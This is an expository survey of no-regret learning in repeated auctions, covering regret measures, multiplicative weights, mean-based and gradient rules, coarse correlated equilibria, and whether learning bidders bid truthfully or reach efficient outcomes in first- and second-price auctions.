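# No-regret learning in repeated auctions and other mechanisms: does it lead to truthful bids or efficient outcomes?

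## What are a truthful mechanism and a no-regret bidder?

An auction is a rule that turns bids into a winner and a price. It is an example of what game theorists call a mechanism, a fixed rule that maps participants' reports to an allocation and payments. Mechanism design, the field that studies such rules, has traditionally assumed that participants reason perfectly about their own interests and about each other. One of its best-known results is an auction in which no bidder can do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to them.

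Much of today's bidding comes from participants who learn from experience rather than reason perfectly. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) describes the usual arrangement in online advertising. An advertiser enters a few key parameters on a website, and a program, often the auction platform's own, then bids for the advertiser in a long sequence of auctions. Such a program typically tracks what different bids would have earned and shifts towards the ones that would have done well, without using a theory of the auction. The question is whether bidders that learn this way, human or software, end up bidding truthfully, as theory predicts for perfect reasoners, or at least reach an outcome where the item goes to whoever values it most.

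### The repeated auction

In the standard model, the seller offers one item of the same type in each of T rounds, using the same mechanism every time. Each bidder has a private value v for the item and earns v minus the price if they win and zero if they lose. Bidders choose from a finite grid of K possible bids, such as whole cents. Kolumbus and Nisan also adopt the common conventions that nobody bids above their own value and that a fair draw settles ties.

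Models differ in how bidders get their values. In some, each bidder keeps one value for all T rounds. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, defend this choice for online advertising, where many auctions take place every second but an advertiser's valuation stays the same for a day or a week. In others, each bidder draws a new value every round. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, use this version with a single buyer and note that it is mathematically equivalent to a population of buyers with fixed values, one of whom arrives at random each round. The choice determines how much bidders have to learn from. If values are fixed, the same bidder can win every round and the loser sees only losses, whereas new draws vary the competition so that everyone wins sometimes.

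### Two auctions, two bidders

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If one bidder values the item at 1, another values it at 0.5, and both bid their values, the first wins, pays 0.5 and gets a surplus of 0.5.

Neither bidder can do better than bidding their value v, whatever the other bids. The winner pays the rival's bid p, so a bidder's own bid determines only whether they win. Winning is profitable when p is below v and loses money when p is above v, and a bid of v wins in the first case and loses in the second. Bidding lower can only miss profitable purchases. For example, if the low bidder, whose value is 0.5, bids 0.3 and the rival bids 0.4, the low bidder misses a gain of 0.1. Bidding higher can only add purchases at a loss.

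Truth is therefore a dominant strategy in the second-price auction, and a mechanism with this property is truthful. In the notation of Aggarwal and colleagues, x is the probability of winning, p is now the expected payment, and the condition is

v·x(v, b′) − p(v, b′) ≥ v·x(b, b′) − p(b, b′)

for every value v, every other report b and every rival bid b′.

The inequality is weak, and in the second-price auction it often holds with equality. Against a rival who bids 0.5, the high bidder earns 0.5 from a bid of 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Against a rival who bids 1, the low bidder earns zero from the truthful bid and from every bid below 0.5. A perfect reasoner can still bid truthfully despite these ties, but a learner who goes by past earnings has no reason to prefer the truthful bid to the others that earn the same. In a strictly truthful mechanism, every false report does worse than the truth by at least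 a fixed margin γ, so there are no such ties. An ε-truthful mechanism may violate the inequality slightly, but no false report gains more than ε over the truth.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. Bidding one's full value guarantees a payoff of zero, so a sensible bidder bids below it, which is called shading. If bids must be in whole cents, a bidder with a value of 1 should respond to a competing bid of 0.50 by bidding 0.51, which leaves a surplus of 0.49. The best response to a bid of 0.20 is 0.21. No single bid is best against both, so the first-price auction has no dominant strategy.

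*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) works out how far perfect reasoners would shade their bids in a simple case. Two bidders draw their values independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose one bids half their value. If the other has value v, a bid b of up to 0.5 wins with probability 2b and earns (v − b)·2b on average, which is largest at b = v/2. Both bidding half their value is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing strategy alone. With n such bidders, the equilibrium bid rises to (n − 1)/n of the value. A bidder needs to know the number of rivals and the distribution of their values to calculate this, which is much of the reason for learning what to bid from experience.

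### Truthfulness, efficiency and revenue

Truthfulness concerns the bids, while efficiency concerns who gets the item. An outcome is efficient when welfare, the total value of the allocation to those who receive it, is as high as possible. Revenue is what the seller collects. Roughgarden and colleagues note that welfare equals the bidders' payoffs plus the revenue, so a lower price moves money from seller to winner without changing welfare. The table shows how truthfulness, efficiency and revenue can vary separately for values 1 and 0.5.

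| Auction | Bids by the high and low bidder | Who bids truthfully | Welfare | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 1 and 0.5 | both | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second-price | 1 and 0.1 | high bidder only | 1 | 0.1 |
| First-price | 0.51 and 0.5 | low bidder only | 1 | 0.51 |
| First-price | 0.3 and 0.4 | neither | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The second row is the most relevant to what learners do in truthful auctions. The allocation is efficient, but the seller receives only a fifth of the expected price. The first and third rows have different bids but nearly the same outcome. In both, the bidder with the highest value wins and pays the second-highest value, to within a cent.

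A truthful mechanism can also be inefficient by design. In a second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.6, bids below 0.6 cannot win. Bidding truthfully is still a dominant strategy, but if the only two bidders value the item at 0.5 and 0.3, the item goes unsold. Sellers accept this because a well-chosen reserve raises revenue on average. Aggarwal and colleagues start from Roger Myerson's 1981 theorem that, with rational bidders, a second-price auction with a reserve earns the most revenue.

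A first-price auction can give the item to a bidder who values it less, even when every bidder reasons perfectly. Roughgarden and colleagues give the equilibrium for two bidders, a weaker one with a value uniform on 0 to 1 and a stronger one with a value uniform on 0 to 2. The weaker bidder faces stiffer competition and shades its bid less. By their formulas, a weak bidder with value 1 bids about 0.67, while a strong bidder with value 1.5 bids about 0.57 and loses.

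### Regret

Learning theory judges a bidder by comparison with what a simpler policy would have earned. Write bₜ for the bidder's bid in round t, rₜ for the rivals' bids and u for the payoff. The regret over T rounds is

R(T) = max over b of Σₜ u(b, rₜ) − Σₜ u(bₜ, rₜ),

the payoff of the best single fixed bid in hindsight minus the payoff obtained. A no-regret learner is a bidder whose average regret R(T)/T goes to zero however the others behave.

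Suppose a bidder with value 1 in a first-price auction can bid 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the rival bids 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7 in three rounds. Always bidding 0.2 never wins and earns 0. Always bidding 0.5 wins twice, for a profit of 0.5 each time, and earns 1.0. Always bidding 0.8 wins all three rounds, for a profit of 0.2 each time, and earns 0.6. If the bidder played 0.8, then 0.2, then 0.5, they earned 0.2, and their regret is the best fixed bid's earnings minus their own, 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. If they had played 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, they would have earned 1.2 and their regret would have been −0.2. Regret can be negative because a bidder who changes bids at the right times can earn more than any fixed bid.

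The formula keeps the rival's bids fixed, even though the rival might have reacted to a different bid. A bidder can therefore have no regret and still have missed a better long-run strategy.

When values change from round to round, a single fixed bid is too weak a benchmark. Braverman and colleagues compare the bidder with the best function from values to bids, and *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) uses the same benchmark for several buyers. A bidder with few possible values can meet this benchmark by running a separate copy of a no-regret rule for each value.

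### Multiplicative weights and its guarantee

A no-regret learner has to randomise, because every deterministic rule fails badly in the worst case, including the obvious one of playing whichever bid has the highest total payoff so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof. An adversary who can predict the learner's next choice gives that choice a payoff of 0 and every other option a payoff of 1, so the learner earns nothing. Over T rounds, at least one option was the learner's choice in no more than half of them. Always playing that option would have earned at least T/2, so the learner's average regret never falls below one half.

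Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge or exponential weights, does this by playing each bid with probability proportional to exp(η·U), where U is the total the bid would have earned so far and η is the learning rate. In the three-round example, the totals for bids of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are 0, 1.0 and 0.6. With η = 1, their weights are 1, 2.72 and 1.82, so the rule plays them in the fourth round with probabilities of about 0.18, 0.49 and 0.33.

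With a high learning rate, a bidder adapts quickly to the data but is easily misled, while a low rate makes bidding steadier but slower to pick up a good bid. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline bounds the expected regret by ηT + (ln K)/η, using weights of the form (1 + η)^U, which are almost the same when η is small. Setting η = √(ln K / T) makes the two terms equal and gives the standard bound of 2√(T ln K). With K = 100 possible bids and T = 10,000 rounds, this learning rate is about 0.02 and the bound on average regret is about 0.043 per round. With a million rounds, the bound falls to about 0.004 per round. Because the bound depends on the number of bids only through its logarithm, a finer grid of bids raises it only slightly.

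### Swap regret

Ordinary regret, or external regret, is the gain from replacing all of a bidder's bids with the single best substitute. Swap regret is the total gain from replacing each distinct bid, in all the rounds where the bidder used it, with the best substitute for those rounds. In the example where the bidder played 0.8, 0.2, 0.5, the best swaps are 0.8 to 0.5 (a gain of 0.3), 0.2 to 0.5 (0.5) and 0.5 to 0.8 (0.2), so swap regret is 1.0, while external regret is 0.8. Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because replacing every bid with the same substitute is one of the permitted swaps.

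Hartline describes a construction, due to Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, that turns any rule with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The bidder runs K copies of the rule, one for each bid. Every round, each copy proposes probabilities for all K bids. The bidder then finds a distribution α such that picking a copy according to α and following its proposal gives each bid exactly the probability it has under α. Each copy receives the round's payoffs scaled by the probability α gives its own bid, so its low regret means that no substitute for that bid would have gained much. The best version of the bound is 2√(K ln K / T) per round, so the construction needs K times as many rounds as plain multiplicative weights for the same guarantee, and few off-the-shelf bidding rules use it.

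### Mean-based rules and gradient ascent

Many theorems about learning bidders assume a different property, which Braverman and colleagues call mean-based. A mean-based rule almost never plays a bid whose past total is clearly behind another's. Formally, whenever one bid's total trails another's by more than γT, the rule plays the trailing bid with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Braverman and colleagues prove that multiplicative weights is mean-based, as is follow the perturbed leader, which adds random noise to the totals and plays the bid with the highest result. Multiplicative weights qualifies because a bid's relative weight shrinks exponentially as its total falls behind. With 10,000 rounds and a rate of 0.02, a bid that trails by 500 has a relative weight of exp(−10), or less than one in 20,000.

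The property does not depend on when the payoffs arrived, so a bid that did very well long ago and badly ever since keeps its rank until the bad rounds have erased its lead.

Online gradient ascent works on the bid probabilities directly. Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, write the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + η·∇u(xₜ)].

Here x is the list of probabilities, the gradient ∇u is the list of payoffs each bid would have earned, and Π moves the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities. In the three-bid example, each probability starts at one third, and the first round's payoffs are 0, 0.5 and 0.2. With a step size η of 0.3, the update adds 0, 0.15 and 0.06. The total is now 1.21, so the projection subtracts 0.07 from each entry to bring it back to 1. The new probabilities are about 0.26, 0.41 and 0.32. With step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, average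 regret falls in proportion to 1/√T. The rule does not in general eliminate swap regret.

*Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) studies a version in which values change each round and each bidder follows the gradient of expected payoff upward, averaged over all possible values.

Two different rules are called gradient ascent, and only one of them is mean-based. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) distinguishes them by when they project. The lazy version keeps a running sum of all past payoffs and projects only to produce the next bid. The greedy version, which Martin Zinkevich introduced in 2003 and which the update above describes, projects every round and carries forward only the result. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) lists online gradient descent (the same method, stated for losses) among the mean-based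 rules, which is correct for the lazy version. Ahunbay and Bichler (2025) prove in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* that projected gradient ascent is not mean-based, and their result applies to the greedy version.

A counterexample from Ahunbay and Bichler shows that greedy gradient ascent is not mean-based. One bid earns 0 and another earns 1 for 10,000 rounds, and then the payoffs reverse. Under the greedy version with a constant step of 0.01, the first bid has probability zero when the payoffs reverse, and then gains 0.005 a round. After 200 rounds the bidder always plays it, although its total payoff is still 9,800 behind the other bid's. The lazy version, like multiplicative weights, would take nearly another 10,000 rounds to switch. A theorem about mean-based bidders therefore covers lazy gradient ascent but not greedy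 gradient ascent.

Multiplicative weights also needs a qualification, because whether it is mean-based depends on its learning rate. Kolumbus and Nisan fix the rate in advance for a known number of rounds. Ahunbay and Bichler cite a remark in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) that the rule stops being mean-based if the rate declines in proportion to 1/√t.

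### What the bidder gets to see

All the rules so far require the bidder to know what every possible bid would have earned. This is called full feedback, or the experts setting. A bidder in a first-price auction has full feedback if the seller announces the highest rival bid after each round, because the bidder can then calculate the payoff from any bid. A bidder who learns only the result of the bid they made has bandit feedback, named after the multi-armed bandit problem of choosing among slot machines.

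Hartline shows how to adapt an algorithm that uses the payoff of every possible bid to a bidder who sees only the payoff of the chosen bid. The bidder estimates the chosen bid's payoff by dividing the payoff received by the probability of having chosen that bid, and estimates zero for all the others. For example, if the bidder bids 0.5 with probability 0.49 and earns 0.5, the estimate is about 1.02. These estimates are far off in any one round but correct on average. Bids with very low probabilities would produce very large estimates, so the bidder also chooses a bid at random in a small fraction of rounds. Multiplicative weights with this change is a version of EXP3, which Braverman and colleagues prove is also mean-based.

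A bidder learns more slowly when it sees only the payoff of the bid it made. For EXP3, the best bound Hartline reports on average regret per round is 2.63√(K ln K / T), where K is the number of possible bids and T the number of rounds. With 100 bids and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.56, which guarantees very little when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It falls to 0.056 after a million rounds. Aggarwal and colleagues assume full feedback for their main results, while Braverman and colleagues prove theirs for both settings.

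## What does the joint play of no-regret bidders settle into?

Regret describes only one bidder's record. To predict prices and winners when every bidder is learning, we need to know the share of the T rounds in which each combination of bids occurred. These shares form a probability distribution, called the time-average of play, which determines each bidder's average payoff and the seller's average revenue. If every bidder has little regret, this distribution is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of bids from which no bidder gains by switching to one fixed bid throughout.

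### From regret to equilibrium

The proof only rewrites the definition of regret. Pick one of the T rounds at random and call the resulting distribution of bids σ. For a bidder whose own bid is a and whose rivals bid r, the average gain from switching to a fixed bid b is

E[u(b, r) − u(a, r)] = (1/T) Σₜ [u(b, rₜ) − u(bₜ, rₜ)] ≤ R(T)/T.

The equality holds because each round has weight 1/T, and the inequality holds because R(T) is the largest such sum over all fixed bids. If no bidder's average regret exceeds ε, no bidder can gain more than ε by switching to a fixed bid, so σ is an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (2023) presents this as a folklore fact, with ε equal to the largest regret of any bidder divided by T. In the earlier multiplicative-weights example with 100 bids and 10,000 rounds, ε is at most about 0.043.

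The gap closes faster if all bidders use an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights, which counts the latest round's payoffs twice. According to *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (2021), ε then shrinks in proportion to 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, rather than 1/√T.

The same argument works for swap regret. Let f be any rule that assigns a substitute to each bid. The average gain from following f is at most the bidder's swap regret divided by T. If this bound goes to zero for every bidder, then in the limit no bidder gains by replacing any particular bid with another, so the time-average approaches a correlated equilibrium.

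### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Game theorists often explain these equilibria with a mediator who draws a combination of actions and privately recommends to each player their part of it. In a correlated equilibrium, a player does best by following the recommendation after hearing it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the player has to decide before hearing it, and does at least as well by committing to follow it as by committing to any fixed action. In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently, so a player learns nothing about the others' actions from the recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Learning bidders have no mediator, but their bids can still become correlated because they react to the same past rounds.

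Hartline uses a version of rock-paper-scissors to show that the three notions differ. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a tie scores −6 for both players. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players pick each action with probability one third, and each loses 2 per round on average because a third of rounds are ties.

In one correlated equilibrium, the six combinations without a tie are drawn equally often, and both players average 0. A player told to play paper knows that the other is equally likely to play rock or scissors. Paper then earns 0 on average, while rock would earn −2.5 and scissors −3.5.

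Suppose a mediator for rock-paper-scissors tells one player to play scissors and the other to play paper, with each player getting scissors half the time. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because following the recommendation earns 0 on average, always playing rock also earns 0, and the other fixed actions earn less. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper can infer that the other has scissors and would switch to rock.

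Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974, and Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial introduced the coarse version in 1978. The condition behind the coarse version goes back to James Hannan, who showed in 1957 that no-regret rules exist. In *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) call the set of distributions that satisfy this condition the Hannan set. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1997, and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in 2000, found simple learning rules that lead to correlated equilibrium.

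No comparable result exists for Nash equilibrium in general. Hartline points out that computing one is intractable in the worst case, even for two players, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, so we shouldn't expect simple learning rules to find one quickly in every game. In two-player zero-sum games, however, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk note that the players' separate action frequencies in any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. Two bidders in an auction are not playing a zero-sum game, because both can profit from low prices at the seller's expense.

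### Four pairs of bids

An example from Kolumbus and Nisan shows how far a coarse correlated equilibrium can be from the usual prediction. Two bidders in a first-price auction both value the item at 1. The usual prediction is that perfect reasoners would push the price to 1 or within a cent or two of it. In the example, the bidders instead always submit equal bids, and the pairs (0, 0), (0.46, 0.46), (0.64, 0.64) and (0.73, 0.73) each occur in a quarter of the rounds.

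A fair draw settles each tie, so a bidder earns half of 1 minus the bid, which is 0.5, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.135 for the four pairs, or about 0.271 on average. The best fixed bid to switch to is just above one of the rival's four bids, since raising it further costs more without winning more often, unless it reaches the rival's next bid.

| Fixed bid | Share of rounds won | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
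| 0.01 | 1/4 | 0.248 |
| 0.47 | 2/4 | 0.265 |
| 0.65 | 3/4 | 0.263 |
| 0.74 | 4/4 | 0.260 |

If bids did not have to be in whole cents, the last three payoffs could come arbitrarily close to 0.27 but not reach 0.271. Neither bidder has any regret, yet the seller's average revenue is (0 + 0.46 + 0.64 + 0.73)/4, or about 0.46. In other coarse correlated equilibria of first-price auctions, the bidder with the lower value sometimes wins.

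The arrangement is stable because a fixed bid cannot adapt to the rival's bid. A bid of 0.01 would win the item almost for free in the quarter of rounds when the rival bids 0, but it would lose all the others. A bid of 0.74 would always win, but the bidder would pay 0.74 even when the rival bids 0.

The example is not a correlated equilibrium. A bidder about to bid 0.46 can infer that the rival will also bid 0.46, and a bid of 0.47 would earn 0.53 instead of 0.27. If one bidder raised each of the four bids by a cent, that bidder's average payoff would be about 0.53, so swap regret is about 0.26 per round, and bidders with no swap regret could not keep bidding this way.

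The example is also a strong coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a stricter condition, because every fixed bid does strictly worse than following the pattern. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022) argues that such equilibria are more self-enforcing than ordinary coarse correlated equilibria and therefore arguably more likely to occur.

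### Some learners reach every such equilibrium

For every coarse correlated equilibrium of a finite game, there are no-regret algorithms whose time-averaged play converges to it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, prove this with algorithms that follow a fixed schedule, building on earlier work by Barnabé Monnot and Georgios Piliouras. In the four-pair example, both programs would bid 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 in turn and repeat. If either program left the schedule, the other would switch to a standard no-regret rule for the remaining rounds. Each program has vanishing regret whatever the other does, because no fixed bid would have earned more while both follow the schedule, and the standard rule provides the guarantee after a deviation.

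The time-average need not settle on a single equilibrium either. Whenever a game has more than one coarse correlated equilibrium, Kolumbus and Nisan construct no-regret algorithms whose time-average keeps moving between two of them forever. The bidders alternate between two schedules in blocks that grow so quickly that each is longer than all the earlier blocks combined. For example, they could alternate between the four pairs and a schedule in which both always bid 0.99, with each block ten times as long as the last. Average revenue to date would then keep moving between about 0.51 and 0.94.

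Knowing only that bidders have no regret, we can therefore predict little more than that the time-average of play will approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which can be large. These scheduled programs are contrived, and nobody would expect an off-the-shelf bidding rule to behave like them. A sharper prediction requires some further property of the rule.

### Dominated bids

An action is strictly dominated if some other action earns more whatever the other players do. Learners without regret may still play such actions, because Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of them. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023) give a version with four actions in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*. The game is symmetric, and the table shows the row player's payoffs.

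| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

B always earns 1/3 less than A, and D always earns 1/3 less than C. Suppose both players choose B in half of the rounds and D in the other half, matching each other in every round. Each earns 2/3. A player who switched to A in every round would earn 1 when the other plays B and 0 when the other plays D, an average of 1/2, and the same goes for C. Both players therefore have negative regret, although they play only dominated actions. They gain more from coordinating than the 1/3 they give up, and a player who switched to a fixed action would lose that gain.

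The example depends on B and D each having a different better alternative. If one bid earns at least γ more than every other bid in every round, as bidding the true value does in a strictly truthful mechanism, each round with another bid adds at least γ to the regret against the best bid. A bidder with total regret R(T) can therefore make other bids in at most R(T)/γ rounds.

Many common rules avoid dominated actions even without such a bid. A mean-based learner in the table's game soon stops playing B, because every round 1/3 more is added to A's total than to B's. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that in two-player games a family of no-regret rules, including regret matching, also stop playing strictly dominated actions. Regret matching plays each action with probability proportional to how much the player regrets not having always played it.

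Ahunbay and colleagues point out that greedy gradient ascent has no such guarantee. If C does well for a while, the projection can reduce the probabilities of A and B to zero, which erases A's lead over B. When conditions change, B can regain probability along with A for a time.

### Co-undominated equilibria

Kolumbus and Nisan show that mean-based learning also excludes some bids that are only weakly dominated. They call a coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player game co-undominated if neither player uses a bid that is weakly dominated against the bids the rival uses in that equilibrium. A bid is weakly dominated in this sense if some alternative does at least as well against all of those rival bids and strictly better against at least one.

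They prove that if the time-average of two mean-based no-regret learners converges, it converges to a co-undominated equilibrium. Suppose the limit were an equilibrium in which a player uses a bid that fails the test. The better alternative earns δ more against a rival bid that occurs in a share q of the rounds, and never earns less against the others. Its lead in total payoff therefore grows by about qδ per round. This lead soon exceeds the mean-based threshold, after which the learner almost never plays the weaker bid. The weaker bid's share of the rounds then falls towards zero, so it cannot belong to the limit, contrary to the assumption.

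The four-pair equilibrium fails the test because it includes a bid of 0. When the rival bids 0, a bid of 0.01 earns 0.99 instead of 0.5, and both bids lose to the rival's other three. After 10,000 rounds, the total for 0.01 would be about 1,225 higher than the total for 0, and a mean-based bidder would have stopped bidding 0 long before then. It would stop using the other three bids too. Against the rival's past bids, always bidding 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 earns about 0.20, 0.23 or 0.24 per round, compared with 0.265 for always bidding 0.47. The bidders average 0.271 only because they change bids in step, which a rule that ranks bids by their totals does not take into account.

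The result covers only learners whose time-average converges, and Kolumbus and Nisan do not prove that mean-based learners' averages always converge.

### Games with two possible bids

Coarse and ordinary correlated equilibrium are the same if each bidder has only two possible bids, say low and high. Let G be the total the bidder would have gained by bidding high in every round where they bid low, and let H be the total from the opposite change. Always bidding high changes only the rounds with a low bid, so it gains G. Similarly, always bidding low gains H. External regret is the larger of G and H, and swap regret is the sum of whichever are positive.

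If G is 3 and H is 2, external regret is 3 and swap regret is 5. With two bids, swap regret is at most twice external regret when external regret is positive, and zero otherwise. So if one vanishes, the other does too, and every coarse correlated equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. With three or more bids, switching to one fixed bid changes several other bids at once, and losses from some changes can offset gains from others. In the four-pair example, changing only the 0.46 bid to 0.47 is profitable, but always bidding 0.47 also changes the other three bids and loses overall.

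### Stable averages and moving bids

Even when the time-average of play converges, the bids may never settle. Last-iterate convergence is a stronger condition, which also requires the probabilities with which bidders choose their next bids to approach a limit. Cyclical play can satisfy the weaker condition. In Hartline's version of rock-paper-scissors, players who take turns responding to each other's last action cycle endlessly through the six combinations that aren't ties, and the time-average of their play is the correlated equilibrium described above.

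Kolumbus and Nisan observe such a cycle in a generalized first-price auction, which sells several advertising slots at once. Higher bidders get better slots, and each winner pays their own bid per click. In their simulation, two multiplicative-weights bidders each value a click at 1 and compete for a top slot with a click rate of 1 and a bottom slot with a click rate of 0.5. Outbidding a rival who bids x earns about 1 − x, while bidding 0 and taking the bottom slot earns 0.5, so outbidding is more profitable until x reaches 0.5, when it becomes better to drop to 0. The simulated bids accordingly climb almost in unison to about 0.5, collapse and climb again.

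The long-run frequencies are nevertheless regular. The share of rounds with bids of at most x is close to x/(1 − x), which is also the distribution of bids in the auction's only Nash equilibrium. But bidders in the Nash equilibrium choose independently, while the simulated bidders nearly match each other's bids in every round. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this pattern, with exactly equal bids, is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A bidder who switched to a fixed bid y of up to 0.5 would win the top slot with probability y/(1 − y) and otherwise get the bottom slot, for an average payoff of 0.5. Keeping to the pattern, with ties for the top slot broken by a fair draw, earns each bidder ¾ ln 2, or about 0.52. The seller receives about 31% of the total value, compared with 33% in the Nash equilibrium. Kolumbus and Nisan have no theoretical explanation for why the learners arrive at this distribution.

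In some games, even the time-average of play can keep moving under ordinary learning rules. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that in a three-action game devised by Lloyd Shapley, the action frequencies of regret-matching players either approach the Nash equilibrium or follow a hexagon around it forever.

Other general results concern where the bids themselves can settle. Boone and Mertikopoulos study a broad family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights and lazy gradient ascent. Earlier work showed that, under such rules, a single point is stable and attracts nearby play only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player has exactly one best response. An auction in which one bidder always loses rarely has a strict equilibrium, because every losing bid earns that bidder zero.

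Boone and Mertikopoulos therefore look at sets of actions. They prove that a set is stable and attracting exactly when it contains every reply that does at least as well as current play. This result is of little use in a first-price auction with values 1 and 0.5, because the only set that contains all such replies contains every possible bid. The loser does no worse by bidding 0, and the winner then does better by bidding 0.01. Against 0.01, the bidder with value 0.5 earns at least zero with any bid up to 0.5. If that bidder wins with 0.5, the bidder with value 1 does no worse with any bid up to 1.

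### When values change every round

The definitions so far assume that each bidder's value stays fixed. If bidders draw new values every round, their choices are better described as strategies, which are functions that assign a bid to each possible value. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2013) uses such functions to define Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response for every value they might have, given the distribution of the others' values.

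A Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium extends this to correlated play. It is a joint distribution over the bidders' strategies from which no bidder gains by switching to one fixed strategy throughout. With sᵢ for bidder i's strategy, vᵢ for their value and −i for the other bidders, the condition is

E[u(sᵢ(vᵢ), s₋ᵢ(v₋ᵢ); vᵢ)] ≥ E[u(s′(vᵢ), s₋ᵢ(v₋ᵢ); vᵢ)]

for every alternative strategy s′. The average runs over the draw of the strategies and a separate draw of the values. The alternative can prescribe a different bid for each value, so the condition amounts to an ordinary no-regret condition for each value taken separately. Strategies may be correlated across bidders, but a bid cannot depend on a rival's current value, which the bidder does not know.

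The link to learning carries over because, at the start of a round, a learning rule already determines how the bidder would bid for each value they might draw. Picking a round at random therefore gives a joint distribution over strategies. A bidder's expected gain from switching to a fixed alternative strategy is at most their expected average regret against the best function from values to bids. In the simplest case, all the probability is on one pair of strategies, as in the equilibrium where two bidders with uniformly distributed values each bid half their value.

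Learning can take longer in this setting. Suppose a bidder has ten equally likely values and runs a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each, updating a copy only when its value comes up. After 10,000 rounds, each copy has had about 1,000 updates. With 100 possible bids, the bound on average regret is then about 0.14, compared with 0.043 if each copy were updated every round. A bidder who sees the rivals' bids can avoid this slowdown by updating all ten copies every round.

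## Do no-regret bidders learn to bid their true values in a second-price auction?

A no-regret bidder learns to bid truthfully if every false bid has a cost. In a strictly truthful mechanism, each false bid adds at least γ to the bidder's regret against always bidding the true value, so the number N of false bids satisfies

Nγ ≤ R(T).

The share of untruthful bids is then at most the average regret divided by γ. With 100 possible bids, multiplicative weights has total regret of at most about 430 over 10,000 rounds. If γ is 0.1, the bidder makes at most about 4,300 untruthful bids, or 43%. Over a million rounds, the regret bound is about 4,300, which allows about 43,000 untruthful bids, or 4.3%. If γ is ten times smaller, the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many rounds.

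Aggarwal and colleagues show that mean-based learners make nearly all of their false bids early, which the bound alone does not imply. Such a learner almost never plays a bid whose total payoff trails another's by more than δT. The true value builds up this lead over every false bid within δT/γ rounds, so from then on the learner plays each false bid with probability at most δ.

### False bids that cost nothing

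In a second-price auction, the margin γ is zero. Bidding below one's value reduces one's payoff only when the rival's bid falls between the two. The earlier argument still shows that a bidder's total loss from false bids is at most R(T), but it doesn't limit how many false bids the bidder makes, because most of them may not reduce the payoff at all.

For the bidder with the higher value, this weaker bound is enough to guarantee an efficient allocation, as long as nobody bids above their own value. Let v be the higher value and w the lower. A truthful bid by the high bidder would win every round, because the rival bids at most w. In rounds the high bidder loses, it would have earned them at least v − w, and in rounds they win, the price would have been the same. The high bidder therefore loses at most R(T)/(v − w) rounds. With values 1 and 0.5 and the regret bounds above, this is at most 860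 of 10,000 rounds, and at most 8,600 of a million (less than 1%). Kolumbus and Nisan reach the same conclusion for co-undominated equilibria.

The price depends on the low bidder, and we can infer very little about their bids from their regret. Once the high bidder always bids above 0.5, the low bidder earns zero from every bid up to 0.5 and has no reason to prefer any of them. Deng and colleagues note that mean-based learners can eliminate dominated strategies one after another, but this may not remove false bids here. Elimination requires the better bid's lead in total payoff to keep growing, and the truthful bid's lead over a lower one grows only in rounds when the rival bids between the two.

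### Two bidders with fixed values

Kolumbus and Nisan study two bidders with fixed values v > w who both use multiplicative weights, start with equal weights on all bids and never bid above their values. They prove that, in the limit, the high-value bidder bids uniformly over the grid points above w, up to and including v. The low-value bidder still makes every possible bid from 0 to w with positive probability, and higher bids are at least as likely as lower ones. The high-value bidder always wins but pays less than w on average.

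In their simulation with values 1 and 0.5, the average price is about 0.27, little more than half the 0.5 that the seller would receive under truthful bidding. Other common learning rules give similar averages: 0.26 for follow the perturbed leader, with much more variation, and 0.256 for a version of it that gives recent rounds more weight.

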